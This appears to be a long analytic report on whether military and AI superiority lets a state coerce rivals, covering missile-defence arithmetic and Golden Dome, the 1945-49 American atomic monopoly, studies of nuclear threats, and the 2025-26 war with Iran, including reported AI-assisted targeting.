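| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 4.5 | 0.9 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 2.25 | 10 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.45 | 64 per cent |
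| 99.8 per cent | 0.09 | 91 per cent |

If a defence stopped nine warheads in ten, several cities would probably still be destroyed. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 45, it would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of stopping each one (the 45th root of 0.9), which means missing only about one in 430.

Several layers of defence could reach that figure even if none of them is nearly perfect. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of what reaches them, only one warhead in a thousand gets past all three. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If all three depend on the same satellites to tell warheads from decoys, a good decoy could fool every layer.

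The same problem limits the benefit of firing several interceptors at one warhead. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that can hit long-range warheads as they coast through space. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. Four fired at one warhead would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it if their failures were independent, but at that rate 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads. A 99.8 per cent chance, also assuming independence, would take eight interceptors per warhead, or 360 for all 45 warheads.

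One overlooked submarine would change these numbers a lot. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) gives the example of a Russian submarine that launches 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would let about ten through.

### Golden Dome

The most ambitious current attempt at such a defence is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for weapons on land, at sea and in space to protect the United States against missiles of every kind, including Russia's and China's.

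The programme's first goals are much more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, outlined two stages in September 2026. The first, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing systems to protect against an attack on America's leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. The second, due by 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. Protecting the leaders would also make American nuclear command harder to disrupt.

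Cost estimates differ widely because they describe different systems. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a hypothetical system that would do roughly what Trump's order requires. CBO had little besides the order to work from. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026), the programme office repeatedly refused to explain its plans. In MeriTalk's *Sen King*, a CBO official says a smaller system could cost less.

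CBO judged that the expensive version of Golden Dome it costed "would not be an impenetrable shield" and could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, as quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost*. A weakened retaliation would be easier to stop, and Lamb and Grego list a "ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks that some experts want the United States to defend against.

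CBO's system includes three ground sites with 60 interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. That is enough to fire four at each of the 45 warheads in the example. If the new interceptors were no better than the current ones, about two warheads would get past this layer on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 15 per cent. The other layers would still have to stop some of the warheads.

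Lamb and Grego write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about 70 years without demonstrating that any system can intercept even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. They don't expect the ground-based system to defend reliably against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years, even with planned improvements. AI could shorten that period by speeding up design and simulation, but nobody can fully test a defence against nuclear attack on the real enemy, and the same is true of a first strike.

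### Why most space-based interceptors would be out of position

Space-based interceptors make up about 70 per cent of the purchase cost of CBO's system. They would hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The missile is a good target then because its exhaust is bright and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit destroys all of them. In the example, the defence would then need 15 hits instead of 45. For a 90 per cent chance of making all 15, it would need a 99.3 per cent chance of stopping each missile.

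The boost phase lasts only three to five minutes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay over Russia and spends most of each orbit too far from any launch site to intercept a missile in that time.

An interceptor that can reach missiles up to 600 kilometres away before their engines stop covers about 1.1 million square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 450 times larger, so it takes roughly 450 evenly spread interceptors to keep one within reach of any given place. If a missile burns out sooner and the interceptor can reach only 300 kilometres, it covers a quarter of the area, and the defender needs about 1,800. A defender could use fewer by choosing orbits that pass over Russia and China more often.

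More careful estimates are similar. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a 2025 American Physical Society study, which estimated that stopping a single older missile could take hundreds of interceptors in orbit, and that a newer solid-fuel missile, which burns out faster, could take at least 1,600. CBO's constellation has 7,800 satellites to stop ten missiles launched at almost the same time, or 780 per missile.

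These ratios apply to missiles launched close together. A constellation can use different interceptors against two missiles launched from opposite ends of Russia, but it has to stop two missiles from the same place with the few interceptors nearby. The 15 surviving launchers would be easier to stop if they were scattered and fired at different times, which is likely if the attack had also disrupted their communications. A missile submarine is harder to deal with because it can fire all its missiles from one place, about one a minute. The delay between launches helps the defence slightly, since satellites move about 450 kilometres in that time, bringing new interceptors overhead.

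The satellites could also fall and burn up within about five years, because the thin air at low altitudes slows them down (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A country wanting a permanent shield would have to keep replacing them. One planning a first strike would need the whole constellation only until the strike, but would have to build it quickly.

Golden Dome may not include these weapons. Guetlein told Congress that high costs might keep them out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). In April 2026, the Space Force hired 12 companies to develop prototypes. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, says that the Pentagon has since dropped several companies from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from the work on software to coordinate the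 satellites.

### Pimpale's case for 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale accepts that a defence would need a huge number of interceptors but argues that AI could make them affordable. He assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so 100,000 could stop ten launched from the same place. If each weighs a tonne and a reusable rocket such as SpaceX's Starship can carry cargo to orbit for $100 a kilogram, launching them all would cost about $10 billion. He guesses that AI and mass production could reduce the price of each interceptor to about $100,000, which adds another $10 billion. The total of about $20 billion is a small part of the American defence budget of over $800 billion a year.

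He is more pessimistic than the American Physical Society about the number needed. With 1,600 interceptors per missile, 100,000 could stop about 60 missiles from one place, far more than a submarine carries. But he assumes very low prices. His main precedent is Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s for thousands of small interceptors, which the government cancelled in 1993 without deploying any. Using an early official estimate, he calculates that they would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.5 million each in today's money. Launches now cost about $1,600 a kilogram, so putting 100,000 tonnes into orbit would cost $160 billion.

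CBO's figures imply a much higher price. If all 7,800 satellites have to be replaced every five years, the system needs about 31,000 over 20 years. Dividing 70 per cent of just over $1 trillion among them gives about $22 million each, more than 100 times Pimpale's figure of $200,000 for an interceptor and its launch. Wilkins also cites an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a nearly perfect space-based layer of up to 85,400 interceptors could cost $6 trillion.

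Pimpale's argument could hold even if his prices are badly wrong. If AI made CBO's satellites ten times cheaper, as he predicts for military hardware in general, 100,000 of them would cost about $220 billion, which the United States could pay over several years. Production might be a bigger obstacle than money. Even with a rocket that carried 100 tonnes, launching the satellites would take nearly one flight a day for three years, and factories would have to make about 90 reliable interceptors a day.

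The size of the constellation also weakens his claim that AI could make defence cheaper than attack. His example compares one $100,000 interceptor with one $1 million missile. But if the interceptors are in orbit, a rival that adds one solid-fuel missile to a salvo could force the defender to add 1,600 interceptors, which would cost $160 million excluding launch costs. The rival would still have the cost advantage if its extra missile cost less than that and survived the first strike.

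Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem because a few sites can protect a large area. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of each interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, and thinks each could carry many small "kill vehicles" that home in on separate warheads. With these improvements, he considers it highly likely that the interceptors could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each. He would combine them with interceptors and lasers in space, and estimates that building a defence against a weakened retaliation would take three to five years.

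### Ways around missile defence

Ground-based interceptors have to distinguish real warheads from decoys. In space, where there is no air to slow it down, a light decoy such as a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Lamb and Grego expect a major attack to include dozens of decoys. A defence that could not tell decoys from warheads would have to shoot at both. If each of the 45 warheads came with nine convincing decoys, there would be 450 targets, and four shots at each would take 1,800 interceptors.

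Pimpale proposes using a laser in space to tell warheads from decoys. A strong pulse would vaporise a little of each object's surface and push the object slightly off course, moving a light decoy more than a warhead. He thinks AI-assisted research could make such lasers practical. Destroying missiles before they release their decoys would also help, if enough interceptors were in position. The rival could respond with heavier decoys, but these would leave its missiles less capacity for warheads.

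Hypersonic glide vehicles are hard to hit because they manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere after a rocket carries them to high altitude. Other systems put a warhead into orbit for part of a circuit so that it can approach from an unexpected direction. Fearon argues that tracking large numbers of such weapons would quickly become computationally impossible. Pimpale replies that a rocket still has to launch them, so boost-phase interceptors can hit them before they start to glide. He also expects a surviving submarine to carry only three to five glide vehicles because they are large and heavy. That number could rise if a rival knew that its ordinary warheads would not get through.

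Other weapons stay out of the part of the sky that the defence covers. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which Fearon links to Russian worries about American missile defence. A submarine could carry it, or it could perhaps wait on the seabed. At its claimed top speed of 100 knots, it would take about 30 hours to cross 3,000 nautical miles, but retaliation does not have to be quick to deter. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon is a major threat, because it can only reach coastal targets. He thinks sonar near large ports could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could destroy it. But most torpedoes are much slower than 100 knots, so they would probably have to meet it head-on.

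A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities before a war. Fearon points out that traffickers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. He cannot see how even a very capable AI could guarantee that it had found every device, or estimate its chance of having done so. But smuggling would be very risky. Each extra device increases the chance of discovery, and a government that found a foreign bomb in its capital might start the war the bomb was supposed to prevent. The devices would also deter the rival only if it suspected they existed, and that suspicion would prompt a search.

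Goldstein and Salib describe a nuclear threat that would not depend on weapons reaching the attacker. A desperate state could threaten to detonate a large stockpile in a remote part of its own territory, hoping that the damage to the world's climate would be intolerable for the attacker too. The threat would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would also destroy what was left of the state.

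## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949: coercion without war

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't need a disarming strike or a missile defence, because no rival could retaliate in kind. Yet the Soviet Union made very few concessions in those years, and nobody has clearly traced any of them to the bomb. This suggests that destructive power alone isn't enough to coerce a rival without war.

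### Bombs, bombers and plans

| Year | Bombs, US government figures | Bombs, Gartner's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The US government kept its nuclear stockpile figures for 1946 to 1961 secret until the energy secretary released them in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but by either count the arsenal was tiny for the first two years. According to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466 in September 1945, when the country had enough material for one or two.

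Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have dropped at short notice. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. The standard bomb weighed about five tons, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In early 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one. By January 1949 there were more than 120 of these bombers and six assembly teams, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. At two days per bomb, six teams would have taken about six weeks to prepare the 133 bombs that the war plan at the time called for.

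That plan would have hit 70 Soviet cities. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that, if every bomb reached its target, the attack would kill about 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost about 27 million people. The committee still wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

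Very few Americans knew how small the stockpile was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that nobody outside a small circle could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Secrecy could have helped the United States bluff, but Moscow may have had a better idea of the stockpile's size than Congress did, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence figures on the production of bomb material.

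### The Baruch Plan

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped that the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Molotov conceded nothing important, and the meeting ended without agreement.

The largest American demand of the period came in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect all countries for secret work. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock, but only after the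 system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan needed Soviet agreement to take effect and never got it.

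The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb project, which Stalin had greatly expanded in August 1945, while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Even after disarming, the United States would have retained the knowledge of how to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union would still have lacked. President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

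Baruch's plan threatened punishment for states that joined and then cheated, but not for states that refused to join. Its failure shows that possessing the bomb was not enough to make Moscow agree to very large concessions, though it does not show that an atomic threat would have failed.

Truman later claimed one success, saying that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran by sending Stalin an ultimatum. The troops had stayed past a deadline in March 1946 and left that May, but nobody has found a record of an ultimatum. Iran had also promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which is another plausible reason for the withdrawal.

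### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Soviets wanted the Western powers to withdraw their new German currency and drop their plans for a West German state. More than two million people in West Berlin depended on supplies from outside.

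The American military governor, Lucius Clay, proposed sending an armed convoy through the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman refused, partly because his military advisers thought they would lose a war that began there. The Americans and British instead flew in about 2.3 million tons of food, coal and other goods. They also stopped exports from western Germany to the Soviet zone.

In July 1948 Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, and newspapers inferred an atomic threat, but none of the planes sent could carry an atomic bomb. Truman also turned down a request to give the armed forces custody of the country's atomic bombs. Stalin continued the Berlin blockade for ten more months and lifted it in May 1949, after the airlift had survived the winter and the Western counter-embargo had begun to hurt.

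The bomb did not compel Stalin to reopen the roads, but the bombers may have deterred him from attacking the airlift. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes but did not try to shoot them down, possibly for fear of an atomic war. Stalin may also have expected the airlift to fail without his help. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) classifies the American signal as deterrence.

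Soviet coercion failed too. The Soviet army was far stronger around Berlin, but West Germany adopted its constitution less than two weeks after the blockade ended. Stalin had taken the American atomic monopoly into account by choosing a form of pressure that he could call off and that left his opponents to decide whether to start shooting.

### Why the monopoly obtained so little

The shortage of bombs explains much of why the atomic monopoly gave the United States so little diplomatic leverage before 1948, but it explains less afterwards. With 50 bombs, the United States could have destroyed Moscow, Leningrad and many other cities if its bombers got through. Yet American diplomacy was not noticeably more successful in 1949 than in 1946.

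Soviet strength in Europe is probably a better explanation for the later years. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and American planners expected to lose most of Western Europe early in a war. Although Stalin could not destroy American cities, he could threaten to overrun Western Europe if the United States launched an atomic attack. The Harmon committee's findings suggest that Western Europe would have remained in danger even after such an attack.

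Moscow also had reason to doubt that Truman would use the bomb over anything less than a major war. The bomb was a weapon for destroying cities, and most disputes of the period concerned currencies, borders and elections. Truman disliked the idea of using it again. A policy he approved in September 1948 reserved the decision for the president without specifying when he would order an attack.

These explanations are hard to separate because they reinforced one another. If the United States had been able to defend Western Europe, an atomic threat would have been less risky to carry out and easier to believe, but also less necessary.

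### Preventive war

Some people thought the United States should fight before the monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy the atomic plants of any state that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, which was closer to coercion than to preventive war. More proposals followed the first Soviet test. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he talked about bombing Soviet atomic sites.

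Truman's government rejected the idea on practical and moral grounds. The policy paper NSC-68, written in early 1950, predicted that a surprise attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that its army could still overrun most of Eurasia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gives similar reasons for the earlier restraint: American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked attack, and they did not want another war or the reputation of an aggressor.

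They also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency named mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test, but some senior officials still did not want to believe the evidence, according to the Modern War Institute's article.

### Which explanations would apply to an AI lead

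A state that leads in AI could have too few robots, drones or interceptors, as the United States had too few atomic bombs in early 1947, but it would not run short of hacking programs, which it could copy at almost no cost.

The hostage problem would be worse against a nuclear-armed rival, because Stalin could threaten only America's allies, while Russia and China today can destroy American cities. An AI lead that did not remove their nuclear weapons would therefore be a weaker basis for coercion than the atomic monopoly was. An AI lead would give more leverage against a state without nuclear weapons. If AI-enabled forces could protect nearby allies and win a conventional war with few losses, that state would have nothing valuable to threaten in return.

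AI might also make threats easier to believe, because a state could use it to do limited harm. No one would have believed a threat to bomb Moscow over a currency reform. A threat to shut down a port for a day is more plausible, and a coercer could carry it out and then threaten a second day. But a cyberweapon is difficult to demonstrate without giving the target a chance to repair the weakness it exploits, whereas the world had already seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. The Modern War Institute's article adds that there may be no clear moment at which superintelligence arrives and no equivalent of the paper filters that detected the Soviet test. A rival might fail to recognize a real lead, or panic when there was none.

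The same article points out that private companies lead AI development and that some release their models openly. A government could not threaten to use a company's system until it had secured the company's cooperation or taken control. Open release could also give the target of the threat part of the same capability.

Moral and political restraint depends on who has the lead. Truman answered to voters who had just been through a world war. A dictator might have fewer scruples, and even an elected government might feel less restraint if its weapons killed few people. American leaders also believed they had time. A government that expected its lead to last only months, rather than become permanent, would have a strong reason to use it at once.

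### Two studies of threats and crises

One monopoly is little evidence for a general rule, so political scientists have looked at larger sets of cases. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) used a dataset of 210 compellent threats (demands for a change, backed by military force) made between 1918 and 2001. A threat counted as a success if the target complied before the challenger had to use force.

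The data contain 50 pairings of a nuclear-armed challenger with a target, and the challenger succeeded in only ten of them, or 20 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* notes that this rate was lower than that of states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to compellence because they cannot seize a disputed territory and using them would greatly harm the challenger's own interests.

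Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear superiority. His main sample covers 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. Each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each state's point of view, which gives 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 54 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for states with the smaller one. Kroenig argues that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a higher risk of one.

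The two results do not directly contradict each other. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether threats make targets change their behaviour, while Kroenig counts any crisis victory, including a successful defence of the status quo. *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which introduced the dataset Sechser and Fuhrmann use, explains that older datasets, including the one Kroenig used, do not separate deterrence from compellence. Kroenig's main sample also includes only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so it excludes cases of nuclear monopoly such as Berlin in 1948.

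Kroenig criticized the other study's data in an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. He pointed out that in some of its statistical models, states with weaker conventional forces or no nuclear weapons were more successful at coercion. He found this so implausible that he thought the dataset must be faulty. A reader replied that the result for conventional forces was statistically significant in only one of 69 models. Another suggested that weak states make threats only when their chances are good.

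Another post on Duck of Minerva raises a more serious problem that follows from that second reply. Success rates may not measure how much a state gains from its power, because strong states can demand more. Suppose a state could get one island by threat without nuclear weapons and two with them. If it raises its demand accordingly, its success rate stays the same even though the bomb has doubled its gains. Nuclear states could therefore have a low success rate and still gain a lot from their threats.

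The main criticism of Kroenig's result is that it is fragile. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the advantage of a larger arsenal disappears under reasonable changes to how cases are coded or which statistical model is used. With only 20 crises, a few disputed judgements about who won can change the result. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) explains such instability by arguing that nuclear crises differ too much for a single average to mean much.

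### Ten nuclear threats

Most cases in both studies involve no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser found such threats in only six of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 pairings and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that their statistics test whether having nuclear weapons helps, not whether nuclear threats work. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Dan Reiter compares the typical case to a police officer directing traffic, whose gun has little to do with why drivers obey.

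Downes and Glaser therefore looked for every case since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat, either in words or through actions such as alerts and tests, and they found ten.

| Year | Threat by | Against | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Complied |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal region | Complied, very likely for other reasons |
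| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | Refused |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | Refused |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Complied |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Refused |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Complied |
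| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Refused |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Complied, very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism and hand over 20 wanted men | Minimal, short-lived compliance |

They count three of the ten cases as successes, those of 1945, 1962 and August 1969. Ten cases are too few to yield a reliable success rate, and in all three successes the target had other reasons to comply. Japan, for example, was losing the war and had just been attacked by the Soviet Union. They list no threat between August 1945 and 1956, so by their count the United States never made a nuclear compellent threat against the Soviet Union during its monopoly.

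The monopoly could have worked without leaving evidence if Moscow gave way before anyone threatened it. Downes and Glaser consider such cases unlikely. A target would expect nuclear threats only over something very important, and a concession that large would be easy to see. The target would also usually do better to wait, since the threat might never come and it could still give in if one did. This argument is weaker for demands that a state never makes because it expects a bad reaction. Stalin may have dropped some ambitions in Turkey or Iran without telling anyone, though that would again count as deterrence.

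Downes and Glaser also explain why superior weapons so often fail to predict the outcome of a dispute. A state that expects a nuclear threat considers it before entering the dispute, so the states that go ahead tend to care a lot or to have a good answer to the threat, as Stalin did over Berlin. Superiority should help much more when the threat is unexpected, because the target entered the dispute without allowing for it. Their main example is Japan in 1945.

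An unforeseen AI weapon could put a rival in a similar position, which is a better argument for coercion through AI than the size of the lead alone. But the effect would be strongest the first time, and the target would have to believe in a weapon it had only just heard of. Rivals that have read years of predictions about superintelligence may also be harder to surprise than Japan was.

### What a coercer needs besides destructive power

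The target has to believe that the coercer can carry out the threat and would do so if refused. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki removed most of Japan's doubts. In 1948 the United States sent bombers that could not drop atomic bombs, and in 1956 the Soviet Union bluffed by hinting at rocket attacks on Britain and France. Downes and Glaser expect a threat to be more credible when the coercer cares a great deal about the issue, has no easier way of getting what it wants and has little to fear in return. A state with a large AI lead would probably have little to fear from weak opponents, but it would often have easier options than using its most destructive weapon.

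The demand must also be clear, and the target must prefer meeting it to suffering the attack. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert so that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle the war. He wanted to hide the alert from the American public, so it was too limited to look serious. He also did not connect it clearly to his demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess what he wanted. In its successful threat against China that year, the Soviet Union demanded only a return to negotiations, which China could grant without giving up any territory.

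Finally, the target needs some assurance that complying will end the danger. In 1945 Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The United States replied that he would be subject to the Allied commander, which implied that he might stay but did not promise it. In 1962 Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Baruch Plan offered much less assurance. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its best protection against American pressure first and trust the United States to disarm later.

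A state that used an AI lead to make rivals stop their AI projects would be making a very similar demand. The rivals would lose their chance to catch up, while the leader would keep the system that made the threat possible. Inspection might be harder than in 1946, because software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. The leader could offer to share its technology or put its system under joint control, but like the United States with its bombs, it would have to decide how much to give up before it was sure the others had complied.

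## Iran and North Korea: superiority over a rival without and with nuclear weapons

The United States has tried for decades to make Iran and North Korea limit or give up their nuclear programmes, and it is far stronger than either. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the United States and Israel bombed it in June 2025 and began a much larger war against it in February 2026. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and no state has tried to invade it or bomb its nuclear sites since. Nuclear weapons therefore seem to protect a weak state from attack. But neither government has met the main American demands, so lacking nuclear weapons did not make Iran much easier to coerce.

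### What the attacks on Iran destroyed

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In talks that spring, the Trump administration had demanded an end to enrichment in Iran, and Iran had refused.

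Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they estimated nine months to a year.

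Two months of war in 2026 did not change that estimate. American forces mainly attacked Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms factories, and had few major nuclear targets left that they could easily destroy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, believes about half of the 60 per cent uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. With further enrichment, the whole stock would be enough for ten bombs. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, said Iran probably keeps it too deep underground for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending soldiers to seize it.

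In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the uranium was, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. The damage may be greater than the intelligence estimates suggest, because Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in the autumn that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that Iran has declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without telling inspectors exactly where it is.

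### AI-assisted targeting

The 2026 campaign was reportedly the first large war in which American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says Claude ran inside Palantir's military platform, the Maven Smart System. During preparations for the war, the system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helped assess damage after strikes. One source said it had cut planning from weeks to almost real time.

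Those details come from unnamed people. Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed only that it used AI tools, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). The command's spokesman said the tools screened data for human analysts and did not make targeting decisions.

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said the early campaign was nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI contributed to that pace, and the military had time to prepare the first strikes.

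O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Finding targets faster does little about the remaining problem, which is uranium that bombs can't reach.

Speed can also lead to more mistakes. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its own findings, so AI's role remains uncertain.

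The United States also wasn't the only country whose side had access to AI. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces.

### Which demands Iran met

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son succeeded him, and Iran kept fighting. A truce on 7 April ended the most intense phase. On 13 April the United States began a naval blockade, according to The Business Times' *Trump signals he may resume war on Iran in 2027*. It lifted the blockade in June after reaching a draft understanding with Iran, then restored it on 14 July when the understanding collapsed. The main demands had these results by late November:

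| Demand | Iran's response |
|---|---|
| Stop or limit uranium enrichment | No agreement, though bombing had wrecked the known plants |
| Give up the 60 per cent uranium | Refused to send it abroad |
| Readmit IAEA inspectors | Allowed visits to the Bushehr power station only |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Refused until the United States ends its blockade and meets other conditions |
| Stop fighting | Accepted the April truce, but later attacked ships and American bases |

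Iran had briefly agreed to do more on inspections. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, records an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025. Iran declared the agreement void ten weeks later.

The United States destroyed a great deal without winning what the war was about. It had neither taken the uranium nor reopened the strait, so it did not meet the test for conventional victory. It also failed to coerce Iran, first with threats and then with bombing. American intelligence agencies concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

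Iran responded to American pressure mainly by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Attacks on shipping pushed the price of crude oil above $119 a barrel in April. According to Gulf News' *Trump*, traffic through the strait in November was still about 65 per cent below its pre-war level. In May, Trump accused Iran of trying to outwait him until the midterm elections, and he later blamed Iran for his party's defeat in them.

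Iran also had little reason to expect that compliance would keep it safe. The United States had abandoned the 2015 agreement while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Israel attacked in June 2025, two days before the next planned round of talks.

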